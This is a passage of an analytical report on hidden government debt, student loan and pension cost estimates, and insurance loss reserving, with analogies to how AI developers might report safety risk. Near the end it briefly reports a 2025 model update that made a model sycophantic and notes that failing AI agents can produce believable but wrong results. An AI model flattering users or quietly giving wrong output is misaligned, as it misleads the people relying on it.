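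The difference may have an innocent explanation. The government might have borrowed €4 billion to lend to students. A loan it expects to get back counts as a financial asset, not spending, so the debt rises but the deficit does not. A fall in the currency might have added €3 billion to the value of its foreign-currency debt. The remaining €2 billion could be concealed spending or a difference in timing between the two sets of records. The adjustment can also be negative, for example when a lender forgives a loan or the government sells shares to pay off debt.

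Economists disagree about how much of these gaps is due to deception. Weber (2012) studied 163 countries from 1980 to 2010 and found adjustments as extreme as −109% and +169% of GDP, with smaller ones tending to occur in countries with more transparent budgets. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006) concluded that EU governments systematically used adjustments to lower their reported deficits after the EU introduced fiscal rules. Seiferling, an IMF economist, objected that such studies left out most of the innocent causes because few countries publish the data. For 22 countries that do, Seiferling accounted for asset purchases, revaluations and other innocent causes. In many cases the remainder was not significantly different from zero, and it was not correlated with transparency. This is good evidence that a large adjustment does not prove deception, but weaker evidence that deception is rare, because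 a government with something to hide is less likely to publish a full balance sheet.

The test also misses items that statisticians leave out of both the debt and the deficit, such as the hospital contract. It can catch only those entered in one but not the other. In the pension example, if the government spends the €5 billion instead of borrowing it, its deficit and its new borrowing fall equally, so the adjustment does not change. The Greek-style swap would change the adjustment, because recorded debt falls by €100 million without a surplus to pay for it, but an analyst could easily mistake that for an exchange-rate gain.

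### Comparing old editions with new ones

Hidden loans sometimes come to light years later, and statisticians then correct the figures for past years. Horn, Mihalyi and colleagues (2024) used those corrections in *Hidden Debt Revelations* to measure how much debt had been missing. They digitised 51 editions of the World Bank's international debt statistics, going back to the 1970s and covering up to 146 developing and emerging countries. For each country and year, they compared the debt first reported with the figure in later editions.

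In Mozambique, for example, state-owned companies borrowed $1.2 billion from Credit Suisse and VTB in 2013 and 2014. The government guaranteed the loans without telling the public or the investors who had just bought $850 million of its bonds. Those bonds were meant to pay for a tuna fleet, which caught less than 5% of the tuna expected. The government was already renegotiating the bonds when *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the guaranteed loans in April 2016, and it defaulted in January 2017. The World Bank's first figure for Mozambique's 2014 debt was $7.1 billion, and its latest is $8.5 billion, a difference equal to 7.7% of GDP.

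Horn and colleagues found that countries in almost every region and income group had understated their debts. If the errors were random, upward and downward corrections would have roughly cancelled out. The missing loans came to $1 trillion, or more than 12% of everything the governments had borrowed. Even the countries with the strongest institutions in the sample reported too little. Loans from other governments and from banks were the most likely to be missing. The total is a minimum, because some loans are never discovered. The method also cannot distinguish a loan that officials concealed from one they failed to record.

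A later version of the study covers 119 editions of debt statistics, up to 187 countries and more than a century. Horn and colleagues put the average upward revision at about 1% of GDP and found similar results for rich and poor countries. That is small compared with most governments' debts, so Mozambique is an extreme case.

The timing of the revisions is more worrying than their average size. Hidden debt builds up in good years and tends to be revealed in bad ones, and nearly half of the past century's government defaults coincided with substantial upward revisions. This is probably because nobody examines the accounts closely while the economy is growing, whereas a default or an IMF programme brings in auditors. Horn and colleagues found no sign that governments time their disclosures for political gain. They also found that restructurings took longer and cost creditors more where more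 debt had been hidden.

Horn and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a government that borrows while lenders are unsure how much it already owes. In the model, removing this uncertainty benefited countries on average as much as a permanent 5.5% rise in income, but closer scrutiny hurt countries that already had large hidden debts. They therefore recommend introducing transparency rules in good times, though that is when governments feel the least pressure to introduce them.

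### Senegal

The revisions to Senegal's debt are far larger than the average. In February 2025 the country's Court of Auditors reported that the 2023 deficit had been 12.3% of GDP, not the 4.9% the previous government had claimed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit shows Senegal's previous government misreported key economic data* (2025). Estimates of the debt then changed several times.

| Figure published | Date of the debt | Coverage | Share of GDP |
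|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audits | End of 2023 | Central government | 74.4% |
| March 2025 | End of 2023 | Central government | 99.7% |
| August 2025 | End of 2023 | Central government | 111.0% |
| August 2025 | End of 2024 | Central government | 118.8% |
| November 2025 | End of 2024 | Whole public sector, including unpaid bills | 132% |
| October 2026 | End of 2024 | Central government and state-owned companies, with revised GDP | about 112% |

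The first three figures are estimates of the same debt on the same day. The IMF published the first correction in March 2025, after a mission to review the Court's findings. It reported the second that August, based on a reconciliation by the audit firm Forvis Mazars. Together the two corrections added 36.6 percentage points to the first figure.

The later changes have other causes. The ratio rose between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 because Senegal kept borrowing. It jumped to 132% because the IMF began counting the whole public sector and unpaid domestic bills, which added 4 points. It then fell to 112% mostly because statisticians revised the country's GDP upwards by about a fifth. The Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF's Good Offices* (2026) uses the revised GDP for both of its figures, putting the debt at 73% before the audit and 112% after it. That comparison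 slightly overstates how much debt was discovered, because the earlier figure is for mid-2024 and the later one is for the end of the year.

Much of Senegal's hidden debt came from loans for publicly known projects, with no ingenious contract like the Greek swaps. Kessler (2025), in *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics*, applied the method of Horn and colleagues to Senegal and found that its foreign debt at the end of 2023 was $5.5 billion higher than the $17 billion first reported. Until 2023, Senegal had mostly disclosed the loans it signed but not all the money it later drew from them. Chinese lenders accounted for about $1 billion of the gap and French lenders for about $500 million. Development banks had also lent large sums that were missing from the statistics.

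The stock-flow test would probably have missed most of this hidden debt. According to the IMF, the audit raised the average deficit for 2019 to 2023 by 5.6 percentage points of GDP a year, or 28 points over five years. The hidden loans identified by March 2025 came to 25.3% of GDP. The 28 and 25.3 figures are not strictly comparable, because GDP changed from year to year, but they are close enough to suggest that the same spending was missing from both the deficit and the debt.

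Kessler points to a better warning sign. Between 2018 and 2023, Senegal signed loans worth 84% of GDP, the third-highest share in the developing world, but reported drawing only 51%. The two figures should normally be fairly close. Lenders also had their own records of what they had paid out. In 2023 and 2025, the World Bank and a group of creditor governments compared such records with borrowers' figures and found only small discrepancies, which Kessler finds hard to reconcile with the new data. The IMF relies on data that governments supply, as its *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* acknowledges.

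The IMF froze a $1.8 billion lending programme for Senegal after the discovery. On September 1, 2026, IMF staff and Senegal agreed on a new one worth $2.2 billion, and the country's bonds fell below half their face value, according to Reuters' *Senegal agrees to restore 'debt sustainability' in return for IMF programme* (2026). Senegal has also asked its foreign creditors to restructure its debt. *Traitement de la dette sénégalaise* (Sane, 2026) reports that the IMF's board was due to approve the programme in November but did not. Late that month, lender governments formed a committee co-chaired by China and France, according to *Dette du Sénégal* (Bassene, 2026). Senegal hopes for agreements in principle in December, a timetable that the financial expert Mouhamadou Dia called somewhat optimistic.

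### Promises that may never fall due

Senegal's loans were ordinary debts that belonged in the accounts under any rules. Mozambique's guarantees were contingent, and some other government promises are not written down. *Contingent Government Liabilities* (1998), by the World Bank economist Hana Polackova, classifies all of these in a grid. It separates direct obligations, which will fall due in any event, from contingent ones. It also separates explicit obligations, which are based on a law or contract, from implicit ones, which are based on public expectations or political pressure.

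| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Government bonds; civil servants' pensions | Future upkeep of public roads; state pensions that the law does not guarantee |
| **Contingent** | Loan guarantees; deposit insurance | Rescue of a failing bank; disaster relief |

The grid classifies obligations by their nature, whether or not anyone has recorded them. For example, the hospital payments are direct and explicit even if the accounts leave them out. Supporting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was a contingent, implicit obligation until September 2008, when the US government took control of both companies and put money into them.

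Implicit promises are the hardest to list because nobody can say exactly how large they are, and because a government has a good reason not to disclose some of them. A bank might take bigger risks if the public accounts showed that the government expected to rescue it.

These promises can be very expensive. In *The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities*, Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues (2016) collected cases in which contingent liabilities fell due in 80 countries between 1990 and 2014. The average cost was about 6% of GDP, twice the yearly deficit that the euro's rules allow, and major bank rescues cost as much as 40%. The bills tended to arrive together and during slumps, when governments could least afford them. The average covers only promises that governments had to honour, so it does not apply to every guarantee on a list.

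### Whether a deficit means anything

In *On the General Relativity of Fiscal Language*, Jerry Green and Laurence Kotlikoff (2006) raise the more basic objection that the size of a deficit depends on the words a government uses to describe its policy, and that the same policy can be described as running any deficit at all.

Suppose a worker pays the government $1,000 this year and receives $1,500 in retirement. The government could call the first payment a tax and the second a pension. Or it could call the first payment a loan, then in retirement repay the worker $2,000 including interest and charge a $500 tax. The worker pays and receives the same net amounts on the same dates either way. But because a loan does not count as revenue, calling the first payment a loan makes this year's deficit and the government's debt $1,000 higher.

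Green and Kotlikoff's argument is sound as far as it goes, and it applies to debt as much as to deficits. In practice, though, a government finds it harder to make several measures look good at once. If it relabels the loan as a tax, its deficit falls, but an estimate of promised pensions goes up. Milesi-Ferretti and Moriyama (2006) found a similar pattern when they compared the balance sheets of 15 EU countries. Before the launch of the euro, governments had cut their debts largely by selling financial assets, so their net worth, which subtracts debts from assets, had not improved. Using several measures makes manipulation more laborious and easier to spot, but it does not refute Green and Kotlikoff, because each extra measure also depends on labels.

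Extra measures help much less when they all come from the same incomplete records. Senegal's reported deficit and debt were broadly consistent with each other, but both were wrong. Auditors found the errors when they reviewed the loans themselves. This is why Irwin, who advises watching several indicators, also calls for audited accounts and for statisticians independent enough to change the standards when new problems appear.

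An AI developer could improve its safety figures in similar ways. If it reported only on the models it currently hosts, it could stop hosting an old open-weight model and drop it from the report while thousands of customers kept running their own copies. This would be like a government moving a loss-making state company off the public books. A published balance of flawed integrations would make this harder, especially if the developer kept every past edition available so that outsiders could see how often it revised its figures upwards. An auditor could check the developer's total against customers' own lists of the models they run, much as a government's reported debt can be checked against a lender's ledger.

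## US student loans and public pensions as estimates of future cost

Senegal's hidden loans had known amounts, so auditors could find the true total in lenders' records. Nobody can look up what a student loan will cost the government, because that depends on what the borrower earns over the next few decades. A government that wants to record that cost early has to estimate it. US student loans and state pensions show how much these estimates can change and who can change them.

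### Recording a loan's cost when it is made

The US government used to record its lending on a cash basis. According to *Federal Student Loans* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, a new loan looked as expensive as a grant because the budget left out future repayments. A guarantee of a private lender's loan looked free, or even profitable if it brought in fees.

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 replaced this with an estimate of lifetime cost. The lending agency forecasts every payment it will make and receive, up to 40 years ahead for student loans. It then converts each payment into its present value, which is what that payment is worth today. If the government lends a student $10,000 and expects repayments with a present value of $9,000, it records a "subsidy cost" of $1,000 when it pays out the loan.

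The U.S. Department of Education expected loans made in fiscal 2025 to cost $25.53 per $100 lent, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). Defaults account for only $2.06 of this. Interest is by far the largest component, because the department expects to collect less from borrowers than it pays the Treasury for the money. Costs vary by type of loan. The department expects to gain $6.49 per $100 on loans to parents and graduate students, and to lose $47.58 per $100 on loans that combine a borrower's older ones.

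Every year the department re-estimates the cost of loans it has already made. It replaces old forecasts with what borrowers actually did and updates the forecasts for the years that remain. When Congress or the administration changes the terms of existing loans, the department records the effect separately as a "modification". The parts fit together much like an opening and closing balance:

current estimate = original estimate + modifications + re-estimates

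Congress has to approve new money for a modification, but the money for re-estimates is available automatically. Congress therefore never has to vote on the extra cost when the original estimate was too low.

### From a $114 billion gain to a $197 billion loss

GAO's *Student Loans* (2022) compared the original and latest cost estimates for about $1.8 trillion of loans that the Department of Education made between fiscal 1997 and 2021. The department first expected to gain about $6 on every $100 it lent, but by fiscal 2021 it expected to lose almost $9.

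| | Cost to the government |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | −$114 billion |
| Policy changes | +$122 billion |
| Re-estimates | +$189 billion |
| Estimate in fiscal 2021 | $197 billion |

Policy changes accounted for 39% of the total swing of $311 billion, and re-estimates for 61%. Even the last figure is provisional, because no year's loans since the programme began in 1994 had been fully repaid.

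Most of the policy cost came from the pandemic. In March 2020 the government suspended payments and interest on most federal student loans, and then extended the suspension several times. The department put the cost of relief up to the end of April 2022 at about $102 billion. Some of that falls outside the $122 billion, which covers relief only to January 2022. Repayment data from the 1990s would not have helped a forecaster predict the suspension.

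The re-estimates mostly concern income-driven repayment plans. These plans set a borrower's monthly payment as a share of income and forgive any balance left after 20 or 25 years, so the department must forecast who will join a plan and what they will earn. From fiscal 2013, new assumptions about which plans borrowers would choose added about $70 billion to the estimated cost. New data and income forecasts for people in income-driven plans added $68 billion, and higher expected defaults added $23 billion. Changes to discount rates reduced the estimate by $63 billion, and changes to the expected length of loans reduced it by $36 billion.

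The split between policy and re-estimates is imprecise, because the department records only its first estimate of a policy's cost as a modification and counts later corrections as re-estimates. In 2008, for example, the department expected a set of changes to add $4 billion to the cost of existing loans. The changes included a scheme that forgives public servants' remaining debt after ten years of payments. By May 2022 the government had forgiven $9.5 billion under that scheme and its temporary extensions. Some of this was on loans made after 2008, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but policy probably accounts for more than 39% of the swing.

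Some errors came from the department's own model. GAO's 2016 report *Federal Student Loans* found that the department assumed borrowers' incomes would not rise with inflation. Correcting this lowered the estimated cost by more than $17 billion. The department also assumed that nobody would switch into or out of income-driven plans, although growing enrollment had helped raise the estimated cost of these plans for loans made between 2009 and 2016 from $25 billion to $53 billion. It later compared its income forecasts with borrowers' actual incomes, found that it had forecast too many high earners, and scaled the forecasts down, which reduced the payments it expected.

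Small changes in such assumptions can greatly change the estimated cost. In a test on 1,000 hypothetical graduate borrowers, GAO cut annual income growth from 5% to 3%, and the estimated cost to the government rose from $10 to $19 per $100 of loans. The department is building a model that follows individual borrowers and can predict switching. In 2022 it hoped to use the model for the 2026 budget, but by January 2024 it was aiming for the 2028 budget.

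### A new law and a smaller loss

The latest accounts show a similarly large change in the other direction. In September 2024 the government's allowance for the value it did not expect to recover from its direct student loans was $432.0 billion. A year later the allowance was $279.5 billion, even though borrowers owed more in total, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Note 4. Loans Receivable, Net and Loan Guarantees* (2026). The accounts for fiscal 2025 therefore show the programme earning $146.1 billion, after a cost of $60.7 billion the year before.

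The main cause was a law of July 2025 that changed the types of loan and repayment plan on offer, not an improvement in borrowers' repayment. Most of the law's effects on borrowers came later. Since July 2026 they have had fewer and less generous ways to repay, as the National Consumer Law Center's *Major July Changes to Federal Student Loan Repayment* describes. The accrual method recorded the expected savings as soon as the law passed, and a future Congress could reverse them just as quickly.

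The $279.5 billion allowance covers only loans that are still outstanding. GAO's $197 billion is the lifetime cost of 25 years of lending, including loans that borrowers have since repaid, so the allowance is not an update of GAO's figure.

The budget for the same year contains a different correction. The U.S. Department of Education's *FY 2025 Final Obligation* lists $34.8 billion in upward re-estimates and $10.4 billion in downward ones, a net cost increase of $24.4 billion. The department re-estimates its loans separately for the budget and for its accounts, and the budget figure probably predates the new law.

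Auditors approved the U.S. Department of Education's 2025 balance sheet without reservations for the first time in four years, but they still found a serious weakness in the department's controls over the data behind its loan estimates. The department warns that slight changes in its methods or data can produce very different results.

### Discounting a pension promise

Most US states promise their employees a pension based on salary and years of service, and they invest money in advance to pay for it. To check whether a fund holds enough, an actuary forecasts the pension payments and converts each one to its present value:

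present value = payment ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the discount rate and n is the number of years until the payment. Suppose a state owes its pensioners $100 million in 30 years. At 7%, (1.07)³⁰ is about 7.6, so the promise is worth about $13 million today. At 3%, (1.03)³⁰ is about 2.4, so the promise is worth $41 million. The state owes the same $100 million either way. If it sets aside $13 million, it will have enough if its investments return 7% a year, but only $32 million if they return 3%.

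Novy-Marx and Rauh (2009), in *The Liabilities and Risks of State-Sponsored Pension Plans*, applied different rates to the 116 main pension plans of the 50 states. The plans held $1.94 trillion in assets at the end of 2008.

| Discount rate | Value of promises | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The states' own, usually 8% | $2.98 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
| Yields on state bonds, adjusted for tax | $3.25 trillion | $1.31 trillion |
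| Yields on US Treasury bonds | $5.17 trillion | $3.23 trillion |

The differences would be slightly larger if all three figures counted the same benefits, because the states' own figure includes some that employees had not yet earned and the other two leave these out. Novy-Marx and Rauh counted only the pension an employee had already earned, which she would keep if she resigned. For an employee with ten years' service and a late-career salary of $40,000, in a plan that grants 2% of salary per year of service, that pension is $8,000 a year.

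They prefer the Treasury rate because a state is almost certain to pay pensions that its employees have already earned. Many state constitutions guarantee these pensions, and some cities have defaulted on their bonds while paying pensions in full. Discounting at a state's own bond yield makes its pension debt look smaller when investors think the state is more likely to default. In 2008 investors judged state bonds riskier and their yields rose, so pension promises discounted at those yields appeared to shrink from $3.50 trillion to $3.25 trillion. Discounted at Treasury yields, the promises grew from $4.36 trillion to $5.17 trillion.

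Another way to value the promises is to ask what an insurer would charge to cover them. Novy-Marx and Rauh (2008), in *The Intergenerational Transfer of Public Pension Promises*, estimated that protecting taxpayers against shortfalls and pensioners against cuts would cost almost $2 trillion. At the time, governments presented the plans as almost fully funded.

### The case for using expected returns

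The states' 8% figure had a basis in past returns. US shares returned an average of 11.4% a year between 1927 and 2008, so a fund with 60% in shares and the rest in safe bonds paying 3% could expect about 8%. A state setting its yearly contribution needs to know how much will cover the pensions, and its best guess at future returns seems a natural place to start. A state can also wait out a bad decade more easily than someone about to retire.

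If a state budgeted for pensions at Treasury rates and then earned 8%, today's taxpayers would pay too much and later ones would inherit the surplus. Treasury yields also move for reasons unrelated to pensions. Investors accept lower yields on Treasuries partly because they are easy to sell, as Novy-Marx and Rauh acknowledge. A contribution tied to Treasury yields would have jumped in 2008, just as tax revenues came under pressure.

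These are fair arguments for using expected returns to plan contributions, though some economists reject them even for that purpose. They are much weaker arguments for using expected returns to value the debt, because what a state owes its employees does not depend on what its pension fund owns. Similarly, a household with a $200,000 mortgage still owes $200,000 after moving its savings into shares.

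Novy-Marx and Rauh took the states' logic to an absurd conclusion. A fund that used futures contracts to bet ten times its own money on the stock market could expect an average return of roughly 90% a year, so by that logic about $750 million would be enough to cover every state's pension promises 15 years later. The strategy would fall short 99.5% of the time, because the high average comes from a few enormous wins. An ordinary fund takes far less risk, but its discount rate relies on the same reasoning. An ordinary fund's worst shortfalls would also come after a market crash, when taxpayers could least afford to fill them.

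The choice of rate still mattered after 2008. In the Pension Research Council's *Unfunded Pension Debts of U.S. States Still Exceed $3 Trillion*, Rauh noted that the median plan assumed a return of 7.75%. If the plans achieved such returns, their shortfall would be about $1 trillion. Rauh considers the pension promises to be safe government debt, and valuing them that way raised the shortfall to more than $3 trillion.

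### Funds that took more risk

A fund that can discount its promises at its expected return has a reason to buy riskier assets. Moving money from bonds to shares raises its expected return and so lowers its reported debt before the shares have earned anything. In 2009 Novy-Marx and Rauh pointed out this incentive but said they could not tell whether officials were acting on it.

Andonov, Bauer and Cremers (2016), in *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates*, compared US public funds with funds that had less freedom to set their discount rates. US company funds, and both public and company funds in Canada and Europe, had to base these rates on the yields of high-quality bonds. They classed shares, high-yield bonds and alternative investments as risky.

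US public funds differed most clearly from the comparison group as their members aged. A fund with many retired members has to pay out sooner, so it would normally hold safer investments. In the comparison group, a 10% rise in the share of retired members was associated with a 1.67% fall in the share of risky assets. In US public funds, the same rise was associated with a 5.93% increase in the share of risky assets and a discount rate 0.75 percentage points higher.

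The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from 7% in 1994 to below 2% in 2012, which should have lowered expected returns and discount rates. Unlike the other funds, US public funds responded by raising their share of risky assets by about 15 percentage points, which helped them keep their discount rates high.

Canadian and European public funds did not behave this way, and neither did US company funds, so neither government ownership nor being American can be the cause on its own. The cause could still be something specific to American state and city politics. Funds whose boards consisted entirely of state politicians held 10 percentage points more in risky assets than funds with no state politicians on their boards. Andonov and colleagues see this as further evidence for their explanation, because politicians have the most to gain from postponing contributions.

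US public funds did not earn especially good returns for the extra risk they took. After costs, they trailed the benchmarks for the assets they held by about 0.51 percentage points a year, while the other groups did not underperform on average. Andonov and colleagues suggest that funds seeking a high discount rate may have bought poor investments, but they cannot rule out lack of skill as the cause.

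Changing a pension fund's assumed rate of return can have a large effect on a state's budget. In 1989 the New York State Common Retirement Fund raised its assumed return from 8% to 8.75%, which cut contributions by $325 million a year and helped to close a budget deficit. The fund's sole trustee was the state's comptroller, a politician. In 2012 the actuary for CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, recommended cutting its rate from 7.75% to 7.25%. Staff calculated that this could raise the state's pension costs by as much as 4.2% of payroll in the first year, and the board cut the rate to 7.5% instead.

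### Whether a wrong estimate is better than none

The student loan estimates look less accurate than an assumption of zero cost. If the department had recorded a cost of zero for every direct loan from 1997 to 2021, it would have been $197 billion away from the fiscal 2021 figure. Its actual estimates were $311 billion away, because they projected a gain, while the fiscal 2021 figure projected a loss. An official forecast of profit may also do harm, since a programme that seems to pay for itself is easier to expand.

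But the alternative for direct loans was cash recording, which would have entered the full $100 as spending for every $100 lent, a far bigger error. Cash recording made only guaranteed loans look free, and the estimates for those loans were more accurate. In GAO's 2005 comparison, the latest cost figures for guaranteed loans made between 1994 and 2002 were close to the original estimates or below them, so the department had, if anything, overestimated the cost.

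The states' reported pension figures were also better than no estimate, even though their discount rate understated the shortfall. The states' headline debt was $0.94 trillion in bonds, which included no pension shortfall. Adding the reported shortfall would have roughly doubled that figure. The total would still have been less than half of the $4.17 trillion that results from using Treasury rates, but much closer to it than the headline figure was.

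The stronger argument for recording an estimate is that other people can correct it. By 2005, re-estimates had already turned some expected gains on direct loans into losses, which gave Congress an early warning about later profit forecasts. Because the department kept its original estimates and logged the reasons for each change, GAO could trace tens of billions of dollars to particular assumptions. Novy-Marx and Rauh could recalculate the states' pension debts because the plans published their discount rates and benefit formulas. A bad estimate is therefore usually better than none if its owner publishes the assumptions and keeps the old versions. A single total without those records could be worse than nothing, because readers would mistake a guess for a measurement and have no way to test it.

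### Choosing the assumptions for AI

An AI developer that recorded expected harm in advance would face the same difficulties. Suppose 1,000 customers run a version of its model with a known weakness, and each installation is expected to cause $1,000 of harm a year until the customer updates it. If half of the remaining customers update each year, the installations will run for a total of 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000 years, and the expected harm is $2 million. If only a tenth update each year, the total is 10,000 years and the expected harm is $10 million, even though the number of customers and the evidence about the flaw are the same.

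Policy could change the figure just as much. A regulator might order customers to remove the vulnerable version within a month, which would eliminate most of the expected harm. Lawmakers might instead postpone a rule requiring customers to update, as the EU did with its requirements for high-risk systems. Better data on past incidents would improve the $1,000 estimate but would not help predict either decision.

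The developer would probably choose the update rate itself and would have a reason to be optimistic. It could announce an ambitious upgrade campaign and reduce its reported risk the same day, much as a pension fund can shrink its reported debt by buying shares. US student loans are partly protected against this because the Department of Education runs the model while the White House's budget office supplies the discount rate and economic forecasts. An outside body could similarly set the update rate for AI developers, ideally using records of how quickly customers updated in the past. If developers also had to publish the number of vulnerable installations separately from the dollar figure, anyone who doubted the official rate could redo the calculation with a different one.

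## How insurers reserve for losses not yet reported

When a van hits a cyclist in late December, the van's insurer may not hear about it until February. The cost still belongs in December's accounts, because the accident happened under a policy the insurer had already sold. Insurers therefore estimate the cost of accidents they have not yet heard about and set money aside. They call this reserve IBNR, short for "incurred but not reported".

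An incurred but not reported (IBNR) estimate covers only harm that has already happened, unlike a student loan estimate. It excludes the risk from a van with worn brakes that has not hit anyone. For AI, it would include failures that happened last month and went unnoticed, but not weaknesses that may cause failures next year.

### Projecting late claims

Insurers usually calculate the reserve with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that claims from recent years will grow as claims from earlier years did. Suppose claims from one year's accidents totaled $100 million a year later and eventually reached $150 million. If claims from a more recent year total $120 million at the same age, the method multiplies them by 1.5 to project a final total of $180 million. The insurer reserves the $60 million difference.

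In practice, an insurer has accidents from several years, each at a different age. This invented example assumes that all claims arrive within three years. Figures are in millions of dollars, and projections are in italics.

| Year of accident | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 140 | 150 | 0 |
| 2024 | 110 | 154 | *165* | 11 |
| 2025 | 120 | *168* | *180* | 60 |

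Each step has its own growth factor. Between the first and second years, claims grew by (140 + 154) ÷ (100 + 110), or 1.4. Between the second and third, they grew by 150 ÷ 140, or about 1.07. Multiplying the two gives the 1.5 that applies to 2025. The reserve also covers growth in claims the insurer already knows about, such as an injury that turns out to be worse than it looked.

Faster reporting can make the method overestimate the reserve. If the insurer launched an app that led customers to report $20 million of 2025 claims sooner, the $120 million reported so far would be equivalent to only $100 million in an earlier year. The final total would be $150 million, and the correct reserve would be $30 million, half the method's estimate.

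The same arithmetic could work on AI incident counts. An analyst who knew when each incident happened and when a database added it could estimate how many of this year's incidents the database has yet to add. But the estimate would include only incidents that somebody eventually reports. It would also be too high if journalists had become quicker at finding incidents.

### Asbestos

The chain-ladder method fails when the past does not resemble the future, and asbestos is the best-known case. For decades American insurers sold liability policies to companies that made or installed asbestos insulation. Many of these policies covered any injury that occurred during the policy year, however late the claim. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. An actuary reviewing 1950 policies in 1970 might have seen that claims had stopped growing long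 before, and used a growth factor of 1.00, which would have projected nothing more to pay.

Court rulings then made the old policies far more expensive for insurers. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers that had failed to warn an insulation worker of the danger. In 1981 another court ruled that insurers could be liable under every policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of disease. Insurers therefore received claims on policies from several decades at once. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a RAND report by Carroll and colleagues, states that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, at a total cost of about $70 billion. Some insurers were still adding to their asbestos reserves in the 2010s.

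AI losses may come to light sooner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for an AI insurance market, argues that hidden risk has less time to build up when developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. That is plausible for flaws that a software update removes, but harm already done can stay hidden. As the plan acknowledges, a failing AI agent can appear to work normally while producing believable but wrong results. If a bookkeeping agent misclassified a company's income in 2025, the tax penalty might arrive in 2029, long after the developer had replaced the model behind the agent.

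When an insurer has little claims history, it can base its reserves on the loss it expected when it set its prices. This is called the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method. If the insurer expected $160 million of claims from a year's accidents and a third are usually reported late, it reserves about $53 million, however many claims it has received so far. The expected loss has to come from a source other than past claims. Early nuclear insurers did this fairly well, estimating one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found that to be the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. But nuclear insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

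### Reserves that suit the insurer

A reserve counts against profit, so a manager who cuts it from $60 million to $40 million makes the company look $20 million better off that year. *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* (Petroni, 1992) compared the reserves US insurers first reported with later estimates for the same claims. Managers of financially weak insurers had set their reserves low relative to those of other insurers.

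Bad luck could explain part of this, because an insurer with unexpectedly expensive claims would look both weak and short of reserves. US regulators also apply a set of financial tests to insurers and look more closely at those that fail several. Gaver and Paterson found in *Do Insurers Manipulate Loss Reserves to Mask Solvency Problems?* (2004) that insurers adjusted their reserves to avoid failing too many of these tests, a pattern that bad luck explains less convincingly.

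Other studies suggest that the problem depends on who checks the figures and what the insurer has to gain. Gaver and Paterson (2001) reported that under-reserving by weak insurers largely disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from the biggest accounting firms. Grace and Leverty (2010), in *Political Cost Incentives for Managing the Property-Liability Insurer Loss Reserve*, found that insurers overstated their reserves where regulators tightly controlled insurance prices, presumably because higher expected losses help to justify higher prices.

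Competition can also push estimates down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that industry critics cite cases in which insurers underpriced a risk to win customers. A low reserve can make such a policy look profitable for years. Researchers could study these biases because US insurers must publish how their estimates for past years have changed.

### One cause and a thousand claims

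In insurance, accumulation risk is the danger that one cause will produce claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The companies' systems may fail independently, or they may all run on one model and fail only when it does.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
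| Chance of a year without claims | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Loss in a 1-in-200 year | About $19 million | $1 billion |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The last two rows determine how much capital the insurer needs. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years. Premiums of a little over $10 million plus a modest amount of extra capital would be enough if failures were independent, but with the shared model the insurer would need about $1 billion. Its customers would have to pay for the use of that money.

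Shared risk can be harder to spot when it is mixed with independent failures. Suppose each company has a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own, and the shared model has a 0.1% chance of failing everywhere. The expected loss is still about $10 million, and the 1-in-200-year loss is about $18 million, slightly less than if all failures were independent. A $1 billion loss in one year is still possible, but it is too rare to affect the 1-in-200 measure.

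*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three model suppliers account for more than 80% of business use. In 2025 OpenAI changed one of its models to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because users found it sycophantic. A court ruling could also raise losses for many AI companies at once, much as asbestos rulings did for companies exposed to asbestos claims. AI agents could also set off chain reactions in one another.

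Many businesses keep a backup model from another supplier, which helps with outages but not with bad advice the first model has already given. Insurers mostly limit their risk by refusing to cover large failures at model suppliers and by capping payouts, typically in the tens of millions of dollars.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Insurers would like an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to approximate how such a rate changes over time by comparing an index of incidents with an index of use. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents and would probably benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

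The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and separate sets of figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of illegal content. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and, with double weight, business spending on access to models. Nearly all the series start at 1 in 2023.

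By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use were therefore 3.77 ÷ 19.26, or about 20%, of their 2023 level. Dropping any one series left the ratio between 11% and 31%. When two were dropped, incidents per unit of use still fell in 35 of 36 combinations, and the exception relied on company figures with little data for 2023.

The fall is less certain than those tests suggest. The study acknowledges that three yearly figures cannot establish a trend and that its incident index mixes very different things. News-based databases have their usual biases, while company figures rise when a company gets better at catching misuse and include harms it prevented. The number of lawsuits depends partly on how keen lawyers are to bring them. Most of the usage data are about consumers, although the study is mainly about businesses.

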